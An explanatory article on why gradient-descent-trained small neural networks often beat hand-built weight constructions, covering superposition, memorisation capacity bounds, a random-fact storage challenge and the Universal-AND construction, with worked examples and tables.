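# Why Gradient Descent Often Outperforms Theoretical Constructions in Small Networks

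## What is being compared when a trained network beats a hand-built one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. People usually find good values for them by gradient descent, a procedure that starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. A researcher can also choose the weights without gradient descent, from a formula, a proof or an explicit recipe. A network built that way is a *construction*. A network whose weights come from gradient descent or a variant of it is a *trained network*. For some small tasks both exist, and the trained network often does better. The measured difference in performance is the *margin*.

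The margin by which a trained network beats a hand-built one is hard to interpret because it depends on the task, on what the experimenters count, and on how much of the construction someone wrote by hand.

### The basic network

Most of the comparisons concern a network with one hidden layer, which textbooks call a multilayer perceptron or MLP. *Compressed Computation* (2025) writes it in two lines:

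y = ReLU(Wv + b)

z = Ry + c

Here v is the list of inputs. Each hidden neuron multiplies every input by a weight from W, sums the results, adds its own bias from b, and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output z is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, with weights R, plus a bias c. Without the ReLU, the two lines would reduce to a single linear map, which cannot compute the AND of two bits.

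A single ReLU neuron can be built by hand to compute the AND of two bits, using input weights 1 and 1, bias −1 and output weight 1. The weights add the two inputs, and the bias makes the sum positive only when both are 1. The inputs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) produce sums of −1, 0 and 0, which the ReLU turns into 0, while (1,1) produces 1.

To train the same network, one needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A common choice is the average squared difference between output and target. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the neuron above keeps its hand-written input weights and bias, but its output weight r starts at 0. Over the four equally likely inputs the loss is (r − 1)²/4, and its slope is (r − 1)/2. With a step size of 0.5, r goes from 0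 to 0.25, then to about 0.44, and the remaining error shrinks by a quarter at every step. (A network like this, with some weights set by hand and the rest trained, is a *hybrid*.)

Real experiments do this for thousands of weights at once. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network of 50 neurons for 100,000 steps using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for every weight. Each step used 8,192 random inputs.

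Gradient descent follows the local slope, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best weights. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained 1,000 copies of some five-neuron networks for each setting, because the networks were hard to optimise, and showed the copy with the lowest loss. A trained network's score may therefore come from a typical run or from the best of a thousand, and the two can differ a good deal.

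### Two features, one neuron

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network must represent or compute with, such as "this text is in French". Features are often *sparse*, meaning that most of them are zero on any given input. Sparsity lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, f₁ and f₂, each independently equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. One hidden neuron stores both. In this example it passes its sum on unchanged, and the ReLU is applied at the output instead. The neuron holds h = f₁ − f₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only f₁ is active, h is 1 and the network correctly outputs (1,0). If only f₂ is active, h is −1 and the network correctly outputs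 (0,1). If both are active, they cancel, so h is 0 and the network outputs (0,0), which is wrong for both features. This is *interference*, an error in one feature's output caused by another active feature that shares its neuron.

The alternative is to use the neuron for f₁ and ignore f₂. With more features and neurons, the same policy assigns each neuron to one feature and ignores the features left over; this is the *naive baseline*. If p = 0.1, the sharing network fails on about 10 of every 1,000 inputs, with two errors each, for a total squared error of about 20. The naive baseline misses f₂ on about 100 of them, for a total of about 100. In general, the average squared error per input is 2p² for sharing and p for the naive baseline, so sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

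The ReLU improves the readout here. Shi and colleagues calculate that a purely linear readout of h explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

Even this comparison depends on how well each network is tuned. The naive baseline outputs 0 for the missing feature, but Shi and colleagues point out that guessing the feature's average would be better. That lowers the baseline's error from p to p(1 − p) and the break-even point from one half to one third. The sharing network can also improve its guess for the ambiguous case h = 0, and it then wins again at every p below one half. For the same task and neuron at p = 0.4, sharing therefore beats the original baseline, loses to the improved one, and beats the improved one after adjusting its own guess.

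Storing features is easier than computing with them. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to output the absolute value of each input, which takes two ReLU neurons per feature if no neurons are shared. They gave 40 neurons 100 features, and when the inputs were sparse enough, the trained networks shared neurons among features instead of computing only 20 of them accurately. Researchers use the term *computation in superposition* when a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons among sparse features. Much of the evidence about margins comes from tasks of this type, because they deliberately limit the number of neurons, so a clever arrangement of weights should improve performance.

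### Why write weights by hand?

One reason to build a network by hand is to prove that a network can do the task at all. Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest for the smallest transformer (the architecture behind language models) that adds ten-digit numbers. He accepts hand-coded entries as proof that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find those weights.

Theorists more often want to know how large a network must be. The classic result is Eric Baum's from 1988, which Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues restate in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020). A network of on-off threshold neurons needs only n/d of them, rounded up, to fit yes-or-no labels on n points in general position in d dimensions. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, that is 100 neurons. With ReLU neurons, four times as many neurons are enough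 to fit arbitrary numerical labels. Bubeck and colleagues also show that the weights in these constructions are far larger than they need to be.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, use far fewer parameters. Their deeper networks memorise N points with roughly √N parameters, or about a thousand for a million points, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, the digits of each weight must then store more information, and they prove that any network that memorises the points with so few parameters must have weights with very many bits each.

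A theorem of this sort shows that some weights suffice, not that they are the best, and its author may never have tried to make them good in practice. Shi and colleagues give the example of a 2024 construction by Hänni and colleagues, which computes the AND of every pair among d sparse inputs with a number of neurons that grows as the eighth power of log d. For a million inputs, that eighth power is about 25 billion. There are about 500 billion pairs, so the construction saves at most a factor of twenty over using one neuron per pair, before accounting for the constant factor.

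Other people start with a trained network and test whether they understand it by trying to write down weights that do the same job. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* for neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They built an artificial network from scratch using the principles they had found, then compared its responses with those of the original neurons across curves of many radii and orientations. The *unexplained margin* is the margin that remains after everything understood about the trained network has gone into the construction, so it measures what is still not understood.

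When a trained network beats a construction, the implications depend on why the construction was built. The proof still holds if the construction was built only for a proof, but if it was supposed to embody a full explanation, that explanation is missing something.

### The yardstick can pick the winner

Training lowers the loss, so comparing networks by loss favors the trained one unless the hand-built one is designed to lower the same loss. Raw loss values mean little to an outsider, so researchers tend to use ratios. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set the loss of their trained network at 1.00 and express the loss of every other network as a multiple of it. The multiple depends on the loss function. If all of a network's errors grow by 10 percent, its mean squared error grows by 21 percent, while the mean fourth power of the error, the loss in their title, grows by 46 percent. Ratios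 are also meaningful only when the task is fixed. Making the inputs sparser changes the task, so Elhage and colleagues decline to compare losses across levels of sparsity.

Accuracy is the share of inputs a network answers correctly. It doesn't measure how close the network came to answering wrongly. For memorisation, a natural measure is the number of facts stored. The experimenter adds random input-label pairs until accuracy falls below a threshold, and using a threshold of 90 percent instead of 100 percent can change the result of the comparison.

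Size is also ambiguous. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a hand-written adder with 95 parameters if every non-zero entry counts, 36 if identity matrices aren't counted, and 28 if the output digits may reuse numbers already stored for the input digits. The adder stores a whole sum in a single neuron's value, which takes at least 11 decimal digits. The 32-bit numbers common in computing hold only about 7, so the network runs in double precision.

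In an invented example, two networks look up the same 1,000 facts, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the right answer.

| Yardstick | Trained network | Construction | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.10 | 0.30 | trained |
| Accuracy | 97% | 100% | construction |
| Neurons | 50 | 200 | trained |
| All weights | 5,000 | 20,000 | trained |
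| Non-zero weights | 5,000 | 2,000 | construction |
| Bits per weight | 8 | 32 | trained |
| Bits in non-zero weights | 40,000 | 64,000 | trained |

The results in the table are consistent with each other, and either network could accurately be reported as the better one, depending on the measure. The construction gives every right answer a probability of about 0.74, enough to rank it first every time, but never with much confidence. The trained network is nearly certain on 970 facts and badly wrong on 30. The construction has many neurons, but most of its weights are zero, and the few nonzero ones need many digits.

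### Exponent and prefactor

A single comparison at a single size hides something else. Performance often follows a power law in the size of the network, such as

facts = c × parameters^a

where a is the *scaling exponent* and c the *prefactor*. On a plot with logarithmic axes the exponent is the slope of the line, and the prefactor sets its height.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trained network with P parameters stores 2 × P facts. Construction A stores 0.2 × P facts, so it has a worse prefactor. Construction B stores 2 × P^0.75, so it has a worse exponent. At 10,000 parameters, the trained network stores 20,000 facts and both constructions store 2,000, so a comparison at that size alone can't distinguish A from B. At 100 million parameters, the trained network stores 200 million facts, A stores 20 million, and B stores 2 million. A is still behind by a factor of 10, while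 B is now behind by a factor of 100.

A construction with a worse exponent falls further behind the trained network as networks grow, which suggests that its basic method wastes capacity. If only the prefactor is worse, the gap stays at a constant factor. Very different methods can scale at the same rate, so an equal exponent doesn't show that the construction uses the same method as the trained network.

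Theorems usually give the exponent but not the constant factor, because the standard notation for such bounds drops constants. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that their fact-storing construction scales at the best rate information theory allows. They also report a gap in capacity between it and trained networks. These results are compatible because two networks can scale at the same rate and still differ in capacity by a constant factor.

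How much a leftover constant factor matters is also unsettled for large trained networks. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported that better architectures and optimisers changed the height of the error curve but not its slope. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, so the coefficients determine practical performance. However, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found architectural changes that improve the exponent. For a network that grows deeper during training, they measured a 1.8-fold reduction in computation relative to a standard transformer at about 10²¹ operations and project a 2.7-fold reduction at 10²⁵, whereas a gain in the prefactor alone would have stayed at 1.8. None of these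 papers concerns hand-written weights, but they give reason not to dismiss the prefactor as an engineering detail.

### How hand-built is hand-built?

The AND neuron above contains no fitted numbers, which is rare among constructions that compete with trained networks. In the basic version from Garcia and colleagues, the input weights are drawn at random, and a formula computes the output weights from the facts to be stored. Their best version also adapts to the particular data. Neither version uses gradient descent, so both count as constructions here, although nobody chose the individual weights "by hand" in the ordinary sense.

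Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's designed networks are partly optimized. To design a replacement for a trained network with 10,000 weights, they first assign each feature a *codeword*, the set of neurons that will serve it. They then fit three numbers that determine the weights: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and an overall scale for the output weights, which otherwise follow from the input weights by a standard matrix formula. They also run a search that swaps neurons between codewords to reduce overlaps. For their best family of codes, the search alone lowers the loss from 1.67 to 1.12 times that of the trained network. A variant copies its codewords from the trained network, so it can test understanding of that network but doesn't show that a person could have designed the network unaided.

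Hybrids, which train only some parts of a construction or start from it and train them all, help show where a trained network's advantage comes from. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) starts from a fact-storing construction with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the output. Training the encoder alone raised the number of facts stored about threefold, training the decoder alone about fourfold, and training both about eightfold. If the two gains were independent, training both would have given about a twelvefold increase. A trained decoder can therefore supply part of what a trained encoder contributes, so one cannot simply divide the advantage between the two parts.

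## How many random facts can hand-written weights store compared with trained ones?

Random facts are a clean test of storage because no pattern connects them. A network that answers many sums correctly may have learned the rule for addition, but if inputs are paired with labels at random, the network can only memorise the pairs. In July 2026, two interpretability researchers publicly challenged others to write weights, without gradient descent, that store as many random facts as a trained network of the same size. Their own entry stored about a tenth as many as the trained network.

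They chose memorisation because they expect much of what a language model holds in its weights to be look-ups, such as which sport an athlete plays. Nobody has yet explained how a trained network stores these facts at the level of individual weights.

### The task and the network

Each fact has two input tokens and one label. Tokens are the units of text a language model reads, usually words or parts of words, but here they are just numbers from a fixed vocabulary. A short program lists every ordered pair of tokens, shuffles the list, keeps one pair for each fact needed, and assigns the labels as evenly as possible. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, there are 10,000 possible pairs, and a typical fact might be "token 17 followed by token 62 gives label 5".

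The researchers began with a full one-layer transformer and trained versions of it with each part switched on or off. Adding the MLP raised the number of facts by between 60 and 373 percent, more than any other change. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, turned out to be dispensable, since simply adding together a separate list of numbers for each token worked as well or better. The challenge therefore uses a much smaller network:

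scores = U · ReLU(E₁[a] + E₂[b])

E₁[a] is a list of numbers, one per neuron, for token a in first position, and E₂[b] is the list for token b in second position. The readout matrix U turns the neurons' outputs into one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. The network has no biases and always has fewer neurons than the vocabulary has tokens.

A binary search measures each network's capacity. If a network can store 1,000 facts but not 2,000, the next test uses 1,500, and so on until the limit is found. The search is run once requiring 100 percent accuracy and once requiring 90 percent. The trained networks get up to 5,000 passes through the facts with Adam, and a given number of facts counts as stored if any one of several runs from different random starts reaches the required accuracy. The search therefore measures how many facts Adam can find weights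 for, which may be fewer than the network could hold. In the earlier experiments, for instance, networks with learned attention stored fewer facts than networks with fixed uniform attention, although learned attention can do everything fixed attention can.

The rules allow formulas, greedy algorithms and even ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear model in one step. They exclude gradient descent and every other general-purpose optimiser, because the algorithm is supposed to serve as an explanation of how the facts get stored.

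### A limit from counting

No method can store more than a certain number of facts, and a counting argument gives the limit. With V possible labels there are V^F different ways to label F inputs. A network with W parameters of p bits each has at most 2^(pW) different settings, and each setting gives only one labelling. To be able to store any labelling, the network therefore needs

pW ≥ F log₂ V

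*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* states that, for a fixed number of bits per parameter, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to F log V, where F is the number of facts and V is the number of possible labels. Storing 10,000 facts with 1,000 possible labels therefore takes at least about 100,000 bits, or about 50,000 parameters if each holds two bits and a little over 3,000 if each holds 32.

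The bound therefore determines the exponent but not the prefactor, which requires measuring how many bits a parameter holds in practice. In Boris the Brave's *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), a small network trained on a random table of bits stored about 2 bits per parameter. The best construction for that task stored 1.58, so the trained network stored only about 27 percent more, but the difference remained unexplained.

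In the challenge, the vocabulary size and the numbers of neurons and labels all grow in proportion to the model dimension d. The parameter count then grows as d², and each fact takes about log d bits, so the number of facts should grow slightly more slowly than d². The trained networks come close to this, with fitted exponents of 1.97 at 90 percent accuracy and 2.04 at 100 percent. The researchers warn against drawing much from the second decimal place.

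### Storing facts in silent neurons

The obvious way to write the weights is to give each label its own neuron, active on that label's facts and on no others. This fails because a neuron can only add a number for the first token to a number for the second. Take four facts:

- (A, X) gives red
- (B, Y) gives red
- (A, Y) gives blue
- (B, X) gives green

The neuron's inputs on the two red facts add up to A + X + B + Y, where each letter stands for that token's weight, and its inputs on the other two facts add up to the same total. So no threshold on the neuron's input can separate the two red facts from the other two, and red needs at least two neurons. Since the researchers don't want to use more neurons than there are labels, the labels have to share them.

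The construction gives every label a codeword of S neurons. A program chooses the codewords so that each neuron belongs to about the same number of them and any two share as few neurons as possible.

The researchers choose the weights so that a label's neurons all output zero on its own facts, and the readout subtracts points from a label for any activity among its neurons. The right label then scores exactly 0, and a wrong label scores less than 0 as long as at least one of its neurons is active. This works because the ReLU gives exactly zero for every negative input. If a label's neurons were instead active on its own facts, they could have any positive value, and a wrong label with a few strongly active neurons could outscore the right one.

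For each neuron, the algorithm sets the token weights as follows:

1. List all the facts whose label uses this neuron.
2. Give weight −1 to the most frequent first tokens on the list, and do the same for the second tokens.
3. If a fact on the list still has no token with weight −1, give both of its tokens weight 0.
4. Give every remaining token weight +1.

Every fact on the list now has either two zero weights or a −1, which a +1 can at most cancel. The sum of its weights is therefore never positive, so the neuron is inactive for that fact. For other inputs, the neuron is active whenever the sum is positive, and the +1s added in the last step make this happen as often as possible. For each network size, the researchers tune S and the share of tokens that count as "most frequent".

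For the four facts above, suppose red uses neurons 1 and 2, blue uses 2 and 3, and green uses 1 and 4, and that a token is frequent if it occurs more than once on a neuron's list. The list for neuron 1 contains the two red facts and the green one: (A, X), (B, Y) and (B, X). B and X each occur twice, so they get −1. All three facts now contain a −1, so A and Y get +1. The list for neuron 3 contains only (A, Y), where nothing repeats, so A and Y get 0 and the other two tokens get +1. With readout weights of −1, the whole network looks like this:

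| | Weights for A, B, X, Y | (A, X) red | (B, Y) red | (A, Y) blue | (B, X) green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | −1, +1, +1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0, +1, +1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 4 | +1, 0, 0, +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Score for red | | **0** | **0** | −2 | −2 |
| Score for blue | | −1 | −1 | **0** | −4 |
| Score for green | | −1 | −1 | −4 | **0** |

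The right label wins on all four facts. Using four neurons for four facts saves nothing; the savings come only at larger sizes. If blue used only neuron 2, it would also score 0 on both red facts and tie with red. Ties like this limit the construction. As facts accumulate, each neuron's list grows, fewer tokens keep their +1, and a wrong label's neurons are more likely to all be silent at once.

### The margin at two thresholds

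The construction, the hybrid and the trained network have the same architecture and size. In the hybrid, the algorithm sets the embedding weights E₁ and E₂, and Adam trains the readout U.

| Network | Facts at 90% accuracy | Facts at 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | baseline | baseline |
| Hybrid | about 3.5 times fewer | about 3.5 times fewer |
| Construction | about 9.7 times fewer | about 27 times fewer at one size, and falling further behind |

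At 90 percent accuracy, the construction's fitted exponent is 1.93 and the trained network's is 1.97, so the gap between them comes almost entirely from the prefactor. At 100 percent accuracy, the construction also has a worse exponent, and the researchers suspect a flaw in their algorithm.

The counting argument suggests that the construction's flaw is a small number of ties. If a perfect storage scheme is allowed to get one answer in ten wrong, the information needed per fact with 1,000 labels falls from about 10 bits to about 8.5, so the scheme could store only about 17 percent more facts. The same allowance reduces the construction's shortfall from a factor of 27 or more to a factor of 9.7. A shortage of space in the weights would not produce such a large improvement, but a few ties would, because at the strict threshold a single tie among thousands of facts makes the whole network fail.

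The hybrid supports the same conclusion. With a trained readout, the margin falls to 3.5 at both thresholds and no longer grows with size. Most of the problem at 100 percent is therefore in the hand-written readout, which uses one negative value for a label's own neurons and zero for the rest. The researchers expect this half to be easier to fix, because choosing a readout for fixed neurons is a form of linear classification, which is well studied. The hybrid doesn't perfectly isolate the readout's effect, though, because they tuned S and the other setting separately for it, so its embedding weights are not exactly those of the construction.

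The remaining factor of 3.5 comes from the embedding weights. The hand-written ones are still much better than random ones, since a network with frozen random embedding weights and a trained readout stored far fewer facts than the hybrid. Its capacity grew faster with size, however, so the disadvantage of random weights may be smaller in larger networks.

Restricting weights to −1, 0 and +1 would explain only part of the factor of 3.5 if trained networks hold about 2 bits per parameter here, as they did on Boris the Brave's task. A weight with three possible values holds at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so the restriction would reduce capacity by about a fifth. The rest of the loss would have to come from which value each weight gets.

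### Trained weights look different

To compare the weights themselves, the researchers trained one network on only as many facts as the construction can hold, and another on as many as it could learn. In the first, the embedding weights form three clusters, a narrow one at zero and a broader one on either side, somewhat like −1, 0 and +1. In the second, the clusters are so spread out that they have nearly merged. The construction's readout has two values, while the trained network's has three clusters, including a large positive one with no counterpart in the construction.

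The hand-written and trained networks differ most in the activity of their neurons. The construction identifies a label by which neurons are silent, whereas the trained networks seem to use patterns of active neurons. The proportions of active and silent neurons are roughly reversed between the two. So they appear to store facts differently even when there are few enough facts for both to get them right.

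A construction could thus match the trained network's capacity without explaining how the trained network works. The researchers supply an example of their own. If the network may have just one neuron more than there are tokens, they can store every possible pair with perfect accuracy:

- Each possible first token has its own selector neuron. The first token's weights push all the other selectors far below zero, so only one can be active.
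- The second token's weights write the answer into that neuron as a number. If the pair's label is number 2, counting from 0, the neuron's value is 3.
- The extra neuron always outputs 1, which supplies the constants that the readout needs.

The network reads the answer by giving each label the score 2vh − v², where v is the label's code and h is the active selector's value. For h = 3, the codes 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8, so the correct code, 3, scores highest. The formula works for any h because it equals h² − (h − v)², which is largest when v is closest to h.

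With 100 tokens and 100 labels, this network stores 10,000 facts in 30,300 parameters, or about 2.2 bits per parameter, similar to the density Boris the Brave measured in a trained network on a different task. But it uses only two active neurons per fact, and the researchers doubt that training would ever find it. A reader suggested extending the trick to narrower networks by ignoring tokens that have no selector. The network would get facts about those tokens wrong, so this would work only if one could choose which pairs to store, and the challenge draws them from the whole vocabulary.

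### Facts as vectors

Other researchers had been working on a closely related problem with vectors as inputs and outputs. For example, an MLP inside a transformer might need to turn a vector that stands for "France" into one that the rest of the model will decode as "Paris". The input vector is the key, and the vector for the right answer is the value. The network has stored the fact if its output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other value. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) call their approach generative because they write down an MLP that stores chosen facts, whereas most earlier work probed trained language models.

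Nichani, Lee and Bietti gave the first explicit construction of this kind in 2024. It relies on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network as if its output changed linearly with its weights. They proved that the number of parameters it needs grows in proportion to F log¹² V. The counting bound has only one factor of log V. With natural logarithms and 1,000 values, the other eleven multiply to more than a billion. The proof also assumes that keys and values are spread evenly over a sphere, which isn't true of the vectors in real language models.

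*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* removes the eleven factors by splitting the work between an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each key into a short list of m numbers, a compressed code for the right value. The decoder expands the code into a full-length output vector. Without this compression, the encoder would have to produce the full vector itself, which would take about d parameters per fact, where d is the length of the vectors.

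The encoder is a gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two functions of the input. One function, the gate, determines which neurons are on. The paper's example uses keys with a 1 in one position, a −1 in another and 0 elsewhere. For instance, the encoder might need to output 7 for the key (1, −1, 0). Applying ReLU to the key gives (1, 0, 0), so only the first neuron is on. That neuron multiplies its gate, which is 1, by a weighted sum of the key's entries. With weights (0, −7, 0), the sum is 7, so the output is also 7. The key (1, 0, −1) switches on the same neuron but uses its third weight instead, so its output can be set independently. Each key has its own weight, so the network is in effect a look-up table in which the position of the 1 picks the row and the position of the −1 picks the column. The selector neurons described above work in much the same way.

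For general keys, the construction uses random weights for the gate. The outputs then depend linearly on the remaining weights, which can be found by solving a system of linear equations for each of the m numbers in the code. The paper proves that each system has an exact solution for almost any set of keys if it has at least as many unknowns as facts.

The decoder is a random matrix. Projecting vectors onto enough random directions nearly preserves their lengths and dot products (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), and the number of directions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors. So m can be about log V, and with roughly m parameters per fact, the total parameter count is proportional to F log V, as in the counting bound.

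How large m must be also depends on how hard the values are to tell apart. The paper measures this with a quantity called *decodability*, written ρ. For each value vᵢ, one looks for the output direction u that best separates it from its closest rival:

ρ = max over the directions uᵢ of the smallest ⟨vᵢ − vⱼ, uᵢ⟩ / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖)

The minimum is over all pairs of different values i and j. The angle brackets denote a dot product and the double bars a length, so the ratio is the cosine of an angle and can't exceed 1. If the decodability ρ is near zero, some value is nearly impossible to single out. The code length m grows as log V divided by ρ², so halving ρ roughly quadruples the size of the network.

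The best output direction for a value can differ from the direction of the value itself. Suppose the possible values are 1 and 2, and the model selects the one whose product with the output is larger. If the correct value is 1, an output of 1 gives the wrong answer, because the scores are 1 for the first value and 2 for the second. Changing the output to −1 makes the scores −1 and −2, so the model correctly selects the first.

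Decodability was defined to build the construction, but it also describes trained networks. For a fixed number of facts, it accounts for more than 97 percent of the variation in the size of network needed, both for constructions and for networks trained by gradient descent. An older measure, coherence, which depends only on the largest overlap between any two values, accounts for about 44 percent for constructions and 10 percent for trained networks. The theory therefore predicts how the difficulty of the task affects the size a trained network needs to be, even though the construction doesn't match the trained network's efficiency.

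### How close the vector constructions come

To store the same number of facts, the encoder-decoder construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the one by Nichani and colleagues. This improvement is large but far smaller than the billionfold difference one would expect from the two bounds if one ignored their constants.

The experiments also varied the number of facts together with the vector length, which was 32, 64 or 128. With many facts in short vectors, the older construction's parameter count rose disproportionately. The new construction's parameter count followed the same slope as that of trained networks at every length, but was larger by a constant factor of about 20.

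With both the encoder and the decoder trained, the factor fell to about 4. The network still has to follow the two-stage plan, so its encoder is trained to reproduce a particular list of numbers for every key, while an ordinary trained network only has to score the right value above the others. A plausible reason for the remaining factor of 4 is that matching these exact numbers uses capacity the task doesn't require, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

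The group's next construction drops the exact targets. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, describe it as a soft look-up. A random first layer turns each stored key into a list of features. To answer a query, the network compares the query's features with those of every stored key and adds up all the stored values, each weighted by its similarity. The matching key has a similarity near 1 and the others have similarities near 0, so the sum is close to the right value. What the other facts contribute is interference. For evenly spread keys and values, Garcia and colleagues show that it is at most in proportion to

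√(F log F / (m d))

where m is now the number of neurons, and m × d is therefore proportional to the number of parameters. To go from 10,000 facts to 20,000 at the same level of interference, the network needs about 2.15 times as many parameters, slightly more than double because of the logarithm.

The best version replaces the random first layer with one fitted to the keys and values by least squares, which is also a one-step method. It needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the construction by Nichani and colleagues, but 6 to 10 times more than a trained network. Inside a transformer, the gap with a trained network shrinks to a factor of at most 3. The keys there are noisy, so both kinds of network need extra parameters to keep a margin between the right value and the others.

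These factors compare the parameters needed to store a fixed number of facts, whereas the challenge fixes the parameter count and measures how many facts the network can store. When capacity is nearly proportional to size, the two measures are roughly interchangeable. But the tasks differ, because the vector constructions use gated neurons and mostly assume keys with no special alignment, which excludes keys made from pairs of tokens. If each token has its own vector and a pair is the sum of two, then (A, X), (A, Y), (B, X) and (B, Y) are the corners of a parallelogram, so they always lie in one plane. Many of the classical memorisation theorems, including Baum's, exclude such inputs, and others need more layers or more neurons than the challenge allows.

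### Later attempts at the challenge

The two researchers came across the encoder-decoder construction just before they published the challenge. In preliminary tests, a version adapted to token pairs stored more facts than either their own construction or their hybrid, but far fewer than the trained network. They kept their own construction because the encoder-decoder one solves a large linear system behind random gates, which seemed to them very unlike what gradient descent would find. They study capacity as a step towards reverse-engineering trained networks. They said that such an adaptation would still be a valid entry to the challenge.

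One reader tried bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input and have no ReLU, and found a formula for the weights. This solution was closely related to the one gradient descent finds, and adding a fact required adjusting all the facts already stored. The reader could not extend the solution to a ReLU network.

One of the two researchers and a colleague then gave the challenge to AI agents, which within days found hand-coded solutions that performed about as well as the trained networks, and sometimes slightly better. The researcher was still checking these solutions and had not released them, so how they store the facts was not yet public. But they mean the factor of 9.7 measured the quality of a first attempt, not a limit on what anyone can write without gradient descent.

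Once capacity was no longer the obstacle, the researcher asked the agents for solutions whose weights and neuron activity also look like those of a trained network, a goal that is harder to define. The reader who had worked on bilinear layers also asked about robustness, which a capacity score does not measure. That reader had found that trained networks keep their facts under a little noise, while one of the alternative solutions did not.

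## Why does a network trained to compute many ANDs ignore the published construction?

One ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two bits, but the task becomes hard when a network must compute more ANDs than it has neurons. In 2024 a group of theorists published weights for this task and proved that the weights work. Adam Newgas trained networks on the same task in *Compressed Computation*, and gradient descent found quite different weights. The most likely reason is that the published weights work only in networks far larger than the ones Newgas trained.

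### The task and the sparse construction

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call the task *Universal-AND*. The input is m bits, at most s of which are 1. The network has one hidden layer of d ReLU neurons. For every pair of bits, some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs must come within a tolerance ε of the pair's AND. A network with one neuron per pair solves the task exactly, but 100 bits form 4,950 pairs, so the challenge is to use far fewer neurons.

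The construction gives each neuron a random subset of the inputs. Each input weight is 1 with probability

p = log² m / √d

and 0 otherwise, and every bias is −1. A neuron is therefore active only when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read off the AND of inputs 1 and 2, the network averages all the neurons that receive both. If those two inputs are on and all others are off, each of these neurons outputs 1, and so the average is 1.

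Interference comes from the other active inputs. Suppose inputs 1 and 3 are on and input 2 is off. The neurons that receive all three inputs output 1, although the AND of inputs 1 and 2 is 0. Only a fraction p of the averaged neurons receive input 3, so the average rises to about p. Each further active input adds at most about p.

A small p thus keeps the error small. The proof is simple because no weight is negative, so interference can only push the result up and one upper bound is enough. But if p is too small, some pairs of inputs share no neurons, since two inputs share only p²d neurons on average. The formula for p sets this average at log⁴ m, which is enough for standard probability bounds to guarantee that every pair's overlap is close to its expected size. For a fixed number of active inputs, Hänni and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of log⁴ m / √d, so a width proportional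 to log⁸ m / ε² is enough to keep the error below ε.

The construction saves neurons only when m is large. For m = 100, log⁸ m is about 200,000 with natural logarithms, before dividing by ε². Unless the constant in the bound is very small, the guarantee requires at least about 40 times as many neurons as the solution without any sharing.

### What training found

Newgas used a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and a trained readout layer. Exactly three inputs were active at a time, so 3 pairs had both members on, 291 had one on, and 4,656 had neither. The loss gave these three cases equal total weight, because otherwise a network could have scored well by outputting zero almost everywhere.

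In the trained network, each neuron's input weights take only two values, typically 0.1 and −0.25. About three quarters of the inputs get 0.1, in no visible pattern. None of the weights is zero, so every neuron responds to every input, and the readout uses every neuron for every pair. These two-valued weights appeared at almost every width from 20 neurons to 10,000, with more noise in the smaller networks. The pattern broke down in some networks when about ten or more inputs were active, especially if there were no more neurons than inputs. Some of these networks only added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by 0.4, while in others the first layer stayed close to its random starting values.

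To see how such weights compute an AND, take any two inputs and sort the neurons into four classes. Class A has the positive weight for both inputs, B1 for the first input only, B2 for the second only, and C for neither. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring all other inputs, the neurons' outputs are:

| Class | Both inputs off | Only the second on | Only the first on | Both inputs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
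| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

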